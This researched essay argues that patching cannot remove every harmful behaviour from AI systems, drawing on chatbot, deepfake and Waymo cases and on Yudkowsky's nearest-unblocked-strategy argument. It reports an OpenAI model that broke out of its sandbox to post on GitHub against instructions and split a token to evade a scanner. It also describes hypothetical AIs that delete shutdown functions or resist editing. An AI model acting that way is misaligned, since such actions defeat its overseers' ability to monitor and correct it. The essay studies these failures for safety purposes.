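# Why debugging cannot remove every harmful behaviour from deployed AI systems

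## What it means to debug an AI system

Debugging an AI system means finding a particular unwanted behaviour, changing the system to stop it, and checking that the change worked. Each such change is called a patch, or fix. The term "debugging" comes from ordinary programming, where a bug is a fault in a program. Developers of chatbots, image generators and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software themselves) debug their products before release and for as long as people use them.

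Patching has achieved a good deal. Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* reports that in 2023 the big companies' chatbots typically declined to explain how to build a bomb or to disclose private information. The article also quotes the computer scientist Bo Li as saying that "it's never possible to patch every hole." These observations are compatible, and much of the argument about debugging is over how many holes remain and how much harm they allow.

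### Harm that is plain once seen

Overtly harmful behaviour is an output or action that an informed observer would recognise as harmful if they saw it, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm. In 2025 Matt and Maria Raine, a California couple, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they allege that the chatbot validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies the allegations and attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's misuse of the product. Other families have brought similar suits, which KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* covered in December 2026 as they reached a San Francisco courtroom. The parties dispute what happened and what caused the deaths, but anyone would agree that a chatbot that urges a teenager towards suicide has failed.

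A second example is the use of image models to undress real people without their consent. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, runs inside the social network X. In late December 2025 it gained a feature for editing posted images, and EUobserver's *Grok's illegal online content* dates the surge of sexual deepfakes from that release. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes how users could undress people, including children, with a photograph and a few words. According to 444.hu's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January.

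An agent's actions can be harmful. Suppose a user asks an agent to fetch a file from a locked server, and the agent exploits a security flaw to get in without authorisation. The word "informed" in the definition matters here because the same commands would be legitimate if the server's owner had authorised the agent to test the server's defences. An observer has to know whether the agent had permission as well as which commands it ran.

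Overt harm is easier to debug than hidden harm. A developer who sees that a system has edited a photograph to undress someone can recognise and label the error, train against it and check whether the training worked. Developers can't do this for a flaw in a long piece of code that no reviewer notices, or for slightly slanted advice that every reader finds reasonable. If debugging leaves some overt harm in place, it will presumably leave more hidden harm. But developers can recognise even overt harm only if somebody checks the output, and nobody does for most uses of a popular system.

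### The cycle of repair

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of one debugging cycle. An update had made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release. Automated evaluations scored it on mathematics, coding and conversation, and in-house experts spent time talking to it. Safety tests focused on what a malicious user could extract and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. A small number of ordinary users tried the new version in a live comparison with the old one. (For its most advanced models, OpenAI also uses red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave.) The scores generally looked good and the trial users liked the model, but some of the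 experts said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it could not check their impression against a measurement, and it released the update.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then began adding tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks, so that every later version would be checked for the failure users had met in April.

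Sycophancy is a borderline case of overt harm, since a single flattering answer can seem kind. That is probably part of why the scores were given more weight than the experts' unease. No one would have needed a score to recognise that an image undressing a child was harmful.

A developer can make a patch in several places:

- In training. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good responses, then has it write responses of its own, scores them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts it so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A patch can add examples of the failure with a better response, or alter the scoring. The company's first notice of the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised a change of this second sort, with more weight on users' long-term satisfaction.
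- In the standing instructions. This is quick, as the Sunday-night change illustrates, and leaves the trained model as it was.
- In a safety classifier, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. The law firm Paul Weiss advises companies that sell image, video and audio generators to give priority to such classifiers, along with filtering the training data and moderating content.
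- In the rules of access, which determine who may use a feature and for what. X announced restrictions on Grok in January 2026. A press report that SoylentNews' *Planned EU ban on nudify apps* reposted has xAI declining to block the outputs and limiting the feature to paying subscribers, who could reportedly go on making the images.
- By returning to an older version, or withdrawing the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT altogether on 13 February 2026, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. A rollback works only if an earlier version lacked the failure.

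If the report about Grok is right, many of the later images came from a decision not to repair the system, so they are poor evidence about what repair can achieve. People who count incidents can easily confuse harm that nobody tried to fix with harm that repair failed to prevent.

After patching the system, the developer has to retest it with the input that caused the problem, rewordings of that input, and ordinary requests that the patch may have made it handle worse.

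### Faults in code and behaviour in weights

In ordinary software, a fault is in code that somebody can read. Suppose an online shop gives a discount on orders of 100 euros or more, but a customer who spends exactly 100 euros does not receive it. The programmer finds the line that tests for "more than 100" and changes it to "at least 100". Every order of exactly 100 euros now gets the discount, and the programmer can explain why.

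A trained neural network has no line of code that produces a particular harmful behaviour. Its code mostly describes how to multiply and add numbers. How the system responds to a request depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers set during training. The largest language models have 100 billion or more of them, according to Science News. Shortly after ChatGPT's release in 2022, the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out that users had got it to teach them how to hotwire cars even though OpenAI had never programmed it to, so there was no instruction to delete.

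So the developer can either train the network further or put a barrier outside it. Further training slightly changes a great many weights, which also affect other behaviour. This can help, because, as Astral Codex Ten notes, training a model against one bigoted statement also makes similar statements less likely, so one patch may cover cases that nobody listed. But the side effects can also be harmful. OpenAI's early assessment of the GPT-4o update was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, combined to make the model sycophantic. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and together the changes had weakened the main signal that held flattery in check. A barrier such as a classifier avoids these side effects because it leaves the weights unchanged, but the network behind it can therefore still produce the harmful output.

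The shop's programmer knows exactly which orders the correction covers, but the developer of a network has to find out by testing what a correction covers. Programmers knew the limits of testing long before there were chatbots. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are $2^{54}$ pairs of such numbers, about 18 million billion. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of those multiplications over its working life, but its users needed all of them to be right because they could not know in advance which ones they would ask for.

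Chatbots have the same problem, with far more possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces could receive $10^{100}$ different messages of just twenty pieces. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test.

Dijkstra argued that testers who treat a mechanism as a black box can only sample its behaviour and may miss whole classes of critical cases, so they should use its internal structure. He also calculated that if a program has $N$ parts, each correct with probability $p$, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly $p^N$. With 1,000 parts, each 99.9% likely to be correct, that comes to about 37%. His remedy, in the lecture *The Humble Programmer* (1972), was to write each program together with a convincing proof that it is correct. Such a proof needs a precise specification and a structure that a person can follow. Developers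 have no precise specification of "never encourage self-harm", and they cannot follow the structure of a network with 100 billion weights.

Programmers have qualified the remark. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* observes that testing every input does prove a function correct when the set of inputs is small and finite. John D. Cook replies that people make mistakes in proofs as well as in programs, and that it is more useful to ask how probable an error is than whether one is possible. That is a fair point, and it shows why "fixed" needs a careful definition.

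### Three claims about a repaired system

A developer who announces that a problem is fixed might mean any of the following:

- No known failure remains.
- The failure rate is below a stated number.
- No failure occurs in any circumstance.

A developer can support the claim that no known failure remains by rerunning the recorded failures and finding that they have stopped. The programmer Ron Jeffries, answering Dijkstra's remark, illustrates the value of such testing with a choice between two word processors, one extensively tested and fixed wherever errors were found, the other never tested. Anyone would choose the tested one. But the strength of the claim depends on how thoroughly the developer searched for failures. OpenAI could have made a similar claim just before the GPT-4o launch, when its behavioural tests looked good but none of them measured sycophancy.

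Supporting a claim about a system's failure rate requires counting failures over many trials that resemble real use. Such a claim can be true even if the system has known failures. A system that fails once in a million uses and is used 100 million times a day would still fail about a hundred times a day, which may be tolerable for rude answers but not for encouragement to suicide.

Testing cannot prove that an AI system will never fail. One reason, which Dijkstra gave for programs in general, is that there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Another is that a language model's output is usually partly random. The same question can get a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one the next, so even testing every possible message once would not rule out harmful answers.

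People who argue that debugging cannot remove every harmful behaviour can accept that it stops known failures and lowers failure rates, even by a lot. They claim only that some harmful behaviour will remain. Critics sometimes confuse these claims by treating one embarrassing transcript as proof that a repair was worthless, and companies sometimes do so by presenting a clean set of test results as though it covered everything.

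Lawmakers have had to choose between these standards too. The European Union's ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. It covers systems built for the purpose and those that companies place on the market without "reasonable safety measures", in the words of the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). According to 444.hu, another firm, Taylor Wessing, reads the ban as covering ordinary image generators if they lack adequate protection and users can predictably get such images from them without real technical modification. On either reading, a single bad image would probably not be enough to show a breach, because the rule requires a serious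 effort at prevention, not the absence of any failure.

People who agree on all of this still disagree about what developers should do. Some favour continued repair. OpenAI concedes that its evaluations will not catch everything and promises to keep fixing problems quickly as they appear in real use. Others think repair leaves the cause in place. During the GPT-4o episode, Fortune (2025) reported expert opinion that targeted fixes might reduce sycophancy a little, but that a full cure would need substantial changes in how companies develop and train models. A third group assumes that some failures will get through and wants to limit the damage they can do. Nicholas Carlini's request in a 2023 talk, quoted by Science News, that nobody use language models to control nuclear power plants reflected this view.

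## The case for finding and fixing failures as they appear

OpenAI is the most prominent defender of fixing failures as they appear. Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, the company releases a system to a limited group, watches how people use it, fixes what goes wrong, and gradually widens access. The argument for this policy has several parts, and someone could accept one and reject another.

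One argument for fixing failures as they appear is that testing before release has limits. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". It had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release, but still did not expect to predict every way people would use or abuse the model. Customers reached the model through OpenAI's own services, so the company could watch for misuse and respond to what people did. It caught the sycophantic version of GPT-4o this way.

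Another part of the case is that early failures are mild enough to learn from. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said it wanted to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. If developers deploy weaker systems first, they make their mistakes while those mistakes do relatively little harm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the point on stage in April 2025, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the future of AI*. His interviewer, Chris Anderson, replied that a good track record isn't the issue when the power of the systems is growing exponentially. Altman agreed that the stakes rise along the way, but said that developers learn to make systems safe by deploying them and getting feedback.

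Anderson's objection concerns the third part, that progress is continuous. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI said it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. That would leave little to practise on, so it would be cautious to hold systems back, as OpenAI first did with the language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It therefore holds that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". This argument is much weaker if a new system is very unlike the last one.

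OpenAI has itself qualified the doctrine. The same statement describes lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones, and in *Planning for AGI and beyond* the company said it would significantly change its plans if the downsides of deployment outweighed the upsides. In September 2026 OpenAI added that it could not assume safety work would keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Miles Brundage, formerly its head of policy research, thinks the doctrine subtly tips OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company* (2025).

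It also matters who is harmed while developers learn from failures. The "relatively low" stakes are low compared with what later systems might do. If ChatGPT did contribute to the deaths that families are suing over, the stakes were not low for the people involved. The risk of such harm is probably the best reason to start with a very small group of users, as OpenAI did with the model in its most detailed example.

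### The long-horizon model of 2026

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which describes problems with an unreleased model trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to restrict what they can access, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation it found a better way to train a small language model. It was told to post the result only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the public benchmark's instructions asked for submissions on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and published its result on GitHub. In another case an automated check blocked its attempt to recover other systems' private solutions, and it disguised its actions to get past the check.

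None of OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had caught this behaviour. The company paused internal access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to keep following its instructions over long tasks. It added a monitor that reviews a whole task and can pause it, because a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to something nobody would approve. It also let the model's users see more clearly what the model was doing. Then it restored limited access.

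The episode roughly fit the doctrine of finding and fixing failures as they appear. Real use exposed a failure that the tests had missed, and the damage was slight: other researchers saw the model's method before OpenAI withdrew the submission, and several built on it.

The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions. It judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, but gave no rates. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards with these incidents in mind, so this was about the easiest test it could have set. It also reported several weeks of limited use without a serious circumvention. On the blog thezvi, a critic praised the pause and the candour of the report, but objected that the safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts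 without removing its motive for making them.

### Few failures within a bounded use

OpenAI concedes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue that repair can still succeed within one well-defined use, such as reviewing contracts from a single jurisdiction, though not across everything a model might do. The paper is a preprint by five independent researchers and one researcher at the security company Palo Alto Networks.

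According to the first proposition, no finite collection of fixes can guarantee a low error rate for every kind of failure if the domain is unbounded and keeps producing new kinds that need different fixes. This is close to true by definition, since it depends entirely on the assumption that new kinds keep appearing.

The second proposition is about a bounded domain. (The authors call it a "deployment patch", which has nothing to do with a patch in the sense of a fix.) It rests on two main assumptions. The number of kinds of failure that a single task can set off grows only with the logarithm of the number of difficult decisions in it, up to a fixed ceiling. And a few kinds account for most of the errors. To get a formula, the authors rank the kinds from commonest to rarest and suppose that the commonest $m$ out of $C$ account for a share $\ln m / \ln C$ of all errors. If the model errs at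 a difficult decision with probability $e$, and each fix completely removes one kind of failure, the error rate left after $m$ fixes is

$$e\left(1 - \frac{\ln m}{\ln C}\right).$$

To get this down to a target $\varepsilon$, the developer needs

$$m \geq C^{\,1-\varepsilon/e}.$$

The paper's main example is an atlas that sorts the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories. With $C = 17$, halving the error rate takes 5 fixes, cutting it to a tenth takes 13, and cutting it to a hundredth takes all 17. The early fixes therefore remove a large share of the errors, but a developer who wants a very low rate must fix nearly every category, and the rare ones are hard to find. By the paper's planning figures, discovering five more kinds of failure takes roughly 15 times as many observed failures, and discovering ten more takes about 220 times as many. The formula also applies to each difficult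 decision separately. A long task contains many such decisions, and the paper acknowledges that keeping the whole task free of error brings the number of fixes needed closer to the full catalogue.

Arbuzov and colleagues present the slow growth of the catalogue as an empirical postulate and its ceiling as a modelling assumption. They note that under a common rival law, the number of kinds of failure would grow considerably faster. They also note that nobody has yet made the decisive measurement, which would track new kinds of failure as reports accumulate within one fixed use.

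Another problem is that their evidence comes mostly from ordinary mistakes. In one set of coding tests, two error types covered 86% of failures. But one of them, the assertion error, mostly means that the program ran and gave the wrong answer, so failures with that label can have many different causes. And encouragement to self-harm, or break-ins by agents, may not fall into categories as neatly as coding errors do.

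Under the paper's definition, a bounded domain has fixed tasks, users, sources of information, safety rules, standard of success, length of work and period of time. ChatGPT, as a general-purpose assistant, has hardly any of these fixed. A developer could try to divide its uses into many bounded ones and catalogue each. This might work quite well for common uses such as homework help, but there would always be others that nobody had thought to list. With OpenAI's long-horizon model, for example, lengthening the tasks was enough to produce failures that the existing tests had missed.

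The definition also leaves out the model. A developer can create new failures by retraining or updating a system, even if its tasks and users stay the same, as OpenAI did when it updated GPT-4o. The developer would therefore need to recheck the catalogue after each release.

### Repairing ahead of the reports

Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) accept that deployed systems need constant repair, but in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, a position paper from the chipmaker Nvidia, they criticise the "reactive flywheel", in which users run into errors, the developer patches those errors, and the cycle begins again. In their example, an automated car was in a fatal crash with a parked fire engine in 2023. No similar crashes followed, so they infer that the developer had patched that situation. In 2025 the same system was in a potentially fatal crash with a parked school bus. If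 the developer had treated the fire engine as one example of a public-service vehicle stopped in traffic, probably with people on foot nearby, it could have covered the bus as well.

The mathematics behind their case is the coupon collector's problem. Someone who collects picture cards by buying packets at random fills most of the album quickly and then waits a very long time for the last few. Let there be $M$ situations in which a system fails. Each round of use reveals one at random, and the developer manages to fix it with probability $p_R$. When $s$ failures remain, the chance of removing one in the next round is $s\,p_R/M$, so the average wait is $M/(s\,p_R)$ rounds. Adding up the waits gives the expected time to remove them all:

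$$E[T_R] = \frac{M}{p_R}\sum_{s=1}^{M}\frac{1}{s}.$$

With 1,000 failures and a fix that works half the time, removing every failure takes about 15,000 rounds of debugging. The first 500 failures take about 1,400 rounds, while the last failure alone takes 2,000.

If the 1,000 failures fall into 100 groups of ten, each with a shared cause, the developer can try to fix a whole group whenever one member appears. The same formula then applies with 100 in place of 1,000. Even if a group-wide fix works only one time in ten, removing all the failures takes about 5,200 rounds. Group-wide repair takes fewer rounds than case-by-case repair as long as it works at least 3.5% of the time. The advantage shrinks if the failures have little in common.

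In this calculation the developer still waits for one failure from each group. The paper's fuller proposal is a "test space", a map of the conditions a system has to handle. For driving, developers could draw up the map from official guidebooks without waiting for any errors, then see which conditions their tests and training had not covered. It is harder to say what the guidebook for a general chatbot would be. Automated researchers, AI systems that find and repair other models' faults, might help fill in such a map.

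Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are generous. They assume that every failure is equally likely to turn up, whereas in a real long tail (the many situations that are each rare but together make up a significant share of use) the last failures would take even longer to appear. They also assume that a fix never undoes an earlier one and that failures arrive by chance. The last assumption leaves out people who search for failures with jailbreaks, inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards, though jailbreaks are becoming harder to find, which is a point in favour of repair.

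### Waymo and the school buses

Driverless cars are the best example for studying how well repairs work over time, because people outside the companies that run them record the failures. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week.

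In *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, a Waymo spokesperson told FOX 7 Austin that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* gives another company figure, of 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. Both figures come from Waymo and depend heavily on which human drivers and roads it chose for comparison. If they are roughly right, a system that its developer repairs in use can be far safer than the alternative while still failing visibly. But the figures don't measure how much the repairs contributed, since the cars might have been safer than people from the start.

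American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus, and move. The feature existed before the release but had not caused this problem, so an update to one part of the system had made another part unsafe.

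Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known case of one of its cars illegally passing a school bus on 22 September. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles. It knew of no collisions and tied 12 citations to the fault. The repair was quick and reached the whole fleet within a fortnight, which no campaign aimed at human drivers could do. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that in December Waymo said it believed its cars now did better than people around school buses, and that it declined the Texas authorities' request to suspend service in the school districts.

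The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on its buses, and they went on recording violations:

- In a letter of 20 November the district counted five incidents that month after Waymo had said it had updated the software, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the fix.
- There was another on 1 December, two weeks after the fix had reached every car. The district told Waymo that the changes had not resolved the issue.
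- More followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January 2026, FOX 7 Austin reported. By then the district's total for the school year was 24. An earlier count in The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* had children visible in seven of at least 22 recordings.
- On 25 March a car passed a bus while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

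NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes the January case. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The behaviour would have looked the same to a bystander, but the cause was a person's mistake, which Waymo's November fix to the prediction problem could not have prevented. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the same bus.

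An Austin school police officer told FOX 7 Austin that the district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles passing its buses, compared with Waymo's 24. The officer also said that about 98% of the drivers who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. Although the second figure makes Waymo look unusually likely to reoffend, it compares a whole fleet, which may meet stopped buses many times a day, with individual motorists, who meet them far less often. A fair test would compare violations per encounter with a stopped bus, which the officer's figures don't measure.

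In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix was adequate for the 2,895 vehicles covered. Most of the incidents the agency knew of happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Only about five of the Austin school district's 24 violations happened after 17 November, so the agency is presumably also counting later cases or other cities.

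Meanwhile, other rare failures kept appearing as people used Waymo's cars. Waymo issued a recall in May 2026 because its cars might slow for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In June it issued another recall, over freeway construction zones, and restricted freeway driving until it could find the causes. According to NHTSA's record, it resumed freeway driving on 25 June, nine days after it began updating the software.

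Supporters of fixing failures as they appear can fairly argue that Waymo did bring its school-bus problem under control, but more slowly than it first announced. In November, the company told reporters that it had received no citations over school buses since March, though that period included the summer holiday, when few school buses run.

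## The case that fixes leave the cause in place

Waymo's November fix addressed one reason its cars drove past school buses, but in January one drove past a bus for an unrelated reason. Some critics of debugging expect a worse pattern, in which the original cause survives the fix and produces a similar failure. Others argue that the most damaging failures are too rare for anyone to fix in time, or that a system that will turn harmful later can behave as well in tests as a safe one.

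### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. His *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, describes how a fix can leave the cause of a bad action in place. Suppose a system picks whichever action scores highest by some criterion, and the developers dislike its top choice, $X$. They add a penalty $P$ meant to cover everything bad about $X$. The system then picks the best remaining action. Whatever made $X$ score well usually makes similar actions score well too, so the new choice is often an $X'$ that differs from $X$ just enough to avoid $P$.

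In Yudkowsky's example, programmers give an AI the goal of producing human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. The programmers make it more capable, and it starts to think of other options:

- It plans to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin.
- It switches to cocaine, so they add a penalty for each drug on the official schedule of prohibited drugs.
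- It plans to research a new drug that is not on the schedule. They penalise the AI for forcibly administering any psychoactive drug.
- It plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin. They extend the penalty to machines in general.
- It plans to pay people to do it. They penalise all involuntary drugging for happiness, and adjust the wording so that the AI won't try to close the better parts of psychiatric hospitals.
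- It plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. They penalise persuasion too.

The AI goes back to the rubbish, and the programmers think they have finished. Later it becomes capable enough to stop them from editing it, and it notices that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

Let $A_i$ be the set of options the AI can think of in round $i$, and $U_i$ its scoring rule. The AI chooses $X_i$, the option in $A_i$ with the highest score. The programmers then add a penalty $P_i$, which is negative for the options they want to exclude, so the new scoring rule is $U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i$. The best option left in $A_i$ now looks harmless, but $A_{i+1}$ is larger than $A_i$. The patch passed its test because the AI had not yet thought of anything worse, and the test could not cover options the AI would only think of later.

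In his story, Yudkowsky generously assumes that the programmers notice every plan before the AI carries it out. He grants that the story might end well if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and never resisted correction, but he wouldn't want to rely on that. He would rather developers listed the kinds of action they approve of than kept adding to a list of forbidden ones. The drawback is that the system can't use any good method its developers failed to list.

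OpenAI's long-horizon model did something similar on a small scale. According to the company's account, quoted on thezvi, a scanner detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password, in one of the model's attempts and blocked it. The model got around the scanner by splitting the token into two fragments, disguising them, and reassembling them while its program ran, so that the whole token never appeared in one piece.

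### Patch-resistant problems

A companion entry, *Patch resistant*, names this kind of problem. A problem is patch-resistant if most simple solutions fail to resolve it and it reappears somewhere else. The entry traces patch resistance to two main sources.

Some actions, such as staying on, help with almost any goal. Suppose programmers write a shutdown function into an AI that can modify itself. The AI deletes the function because it can achieve more if it keeps running. When the programmers penalise deletion, the AI writes a second function that restarts it after each shutdown. When they penalise running after a shutdown, it builds another system to carry on its work while it is technically off.

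The other source is that what people want is complicated. An AI told to produce smiles might propose pinning people's lips into position, and each more careful definition of happiness would have its own strange extreme.

A patch-resistant problem may still be solvable. The entry gives an example from the history of AI. A burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake, which could also have set it off. Early researchers tried to express such reasoning in formal logic, but this was the wrong kind of representation, and they needed more and more special rules for the exceptions. Causal models, which represent what causes what, later handled the exceptions compactly.

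In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* (If Anyone Builds It), MIRI's researchers recall finding ways the obvious patches for the shutdown problem would fail. They also searched for a less shallow solution, which turned out to be much harder than they had expected.

### Eurisko's fleets

Yudkowsky's example is imaginary, but there is a reported case from a wargame in the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote a program called Eurisko that searched for useful rules of thumb. He entered its fleet designs in a national tournament for Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design fleets under a long rulebook and then use them in battle.

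Eurisko generated fleets, simulated battles between them, and learned from the winners. Lenat writes in *EURISKO* that most entrants in 1981 brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. It also had one tiny ship that no reasonable enemy could hit. If the battle went badly, the rest of the fleet could withdraw behind this ship, repair itself and start again. The fleet won the tournament, and the organisers banned repairs.

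The organisers changed other rules too. Each fleet had to keep some of its tonnage out of battle as fuel tenders. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, explains that his fleet used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The organisers made the swap slower. By Lenat's account, the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. In one new trick, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid reducing the whole fleet's agility. Lenat won again in 1982.

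The self-sinking ship fits Yudkowsky's pattern well, since it was another way to get a damaged ship out of the line. But most of the 1982 fleet was fast and had no armour, almost the opposite of the previous year's fleet. So the strategy that replaces a blocked one need not closely resemble it. The search for gaps in the rules continued from one year to the next, even though many of the old designs were dropped.

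This is one case, and the details come from Lenat, who won. He reviewed Eurisko's results about every 12 hours of computing, throwing out rules he thought bad and rewarding those he liked, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* also reports that the program had some help from its inventor. His involvement matters for claims about what Eurisko could do alone, but less for the argument about patches, because the organisers faced the same search whoever was conducting it.

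### Learning the rule behind the patches

The programmers in Yudkowsky's story write each prohibition by hand, and the AI takes it literally. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong asked whether a system could learn what the prohibitions have in common. His example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner tells it not to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one, then a red one. A better robot would treat the prohibitions as examples and conclude that it shouldn't break any vase.

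Armstrong then made the task harder. Suppose the patches are "don't break vases", "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings". Could a robot infer from enough examples like these that it must not imprison small children? He left the question open, and worried that the robot might learn to manipulate the person giving the examples instead. (He later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post.)

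Yudkowsky was pessimistic about this approach. He argued that a word like "poisonous" feels simple to people but covers a very irregular set of molecules, and that "low-value" covers an even more irregular set of things. A set of examples chosen by people would therefore probably miss some of the ways in which an action can be bad. This argument is weaker for language models, because they learn from a huge amount of human writing before anyone gives them a prohibition. A chatbot can already explain why imprisoning children is wrong. Training may still not make it act on that knowledge in cases nobody listed, and researchers can test this with experiments on how fixes generalise.

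Another reply, in *Chaining the evil genie*, is that an AI that makes paperclips doesn't value conquering humanity for its own sake, so a penalty only has to outweigh what the AI would gain from conquest. Conquest also involves steps, such as disabling the military, that ordinary paperclip-making doesn't, and developers can penalise those steps without making the AI useless. This works best when the harmful steps are separate from the task itself, and less well in Yudkowsky's example, where drugging people is close to what the programmers asked for. The penalty still has to cover every form of conquest the AI might think of.

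### Systems that search and systems that err

Arbital lists the conditions under which Yudkowsky's argument applies. First, the system must be searching, so that when $X$ is blocked it may find an $X'$ that meets the same criterion. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to check all the alternatives. Noughts and crosses fails this condition, because a programmer who forbids the centre square can verify that no other square plays the same role. Third, the developers must be unable to define exactly what they want. Chess is rich but fails this condition, because a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't need an endless series of patches to specify which positions are good.

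In a reply to the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with most of this but thought sensible developers would not build a system that maximises some goal and then rules out bad solutions one at a time, because that design looked "totally doomed" for many reasons. Yudkowsky suspected that their real disagreement was over whether advanced systems will end up maximising something over a rich set of options, whatever their designers intend.

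A chatbot that merely makes a mistake doesn't meet the condition about searching. If it gives the wrong dose of a medicine because its training data contained an error, the wrong dose serves no purpose, so correcting it gives the chatbot no reason to find another. But the cause of a corrected mistake may still produce similar ones. Yudkowsky imagines a weak chess program that, for some odd reason, keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If its programmer forbids that move, it may throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason.

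Training is also a search for whatever scores well, even when the finished chatbot doesn't plan. If users' ratings reward flattery and a developer penalises one flattering phrase, further training may well favour a different one. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to change the scoring itself, which determines what this search favours.

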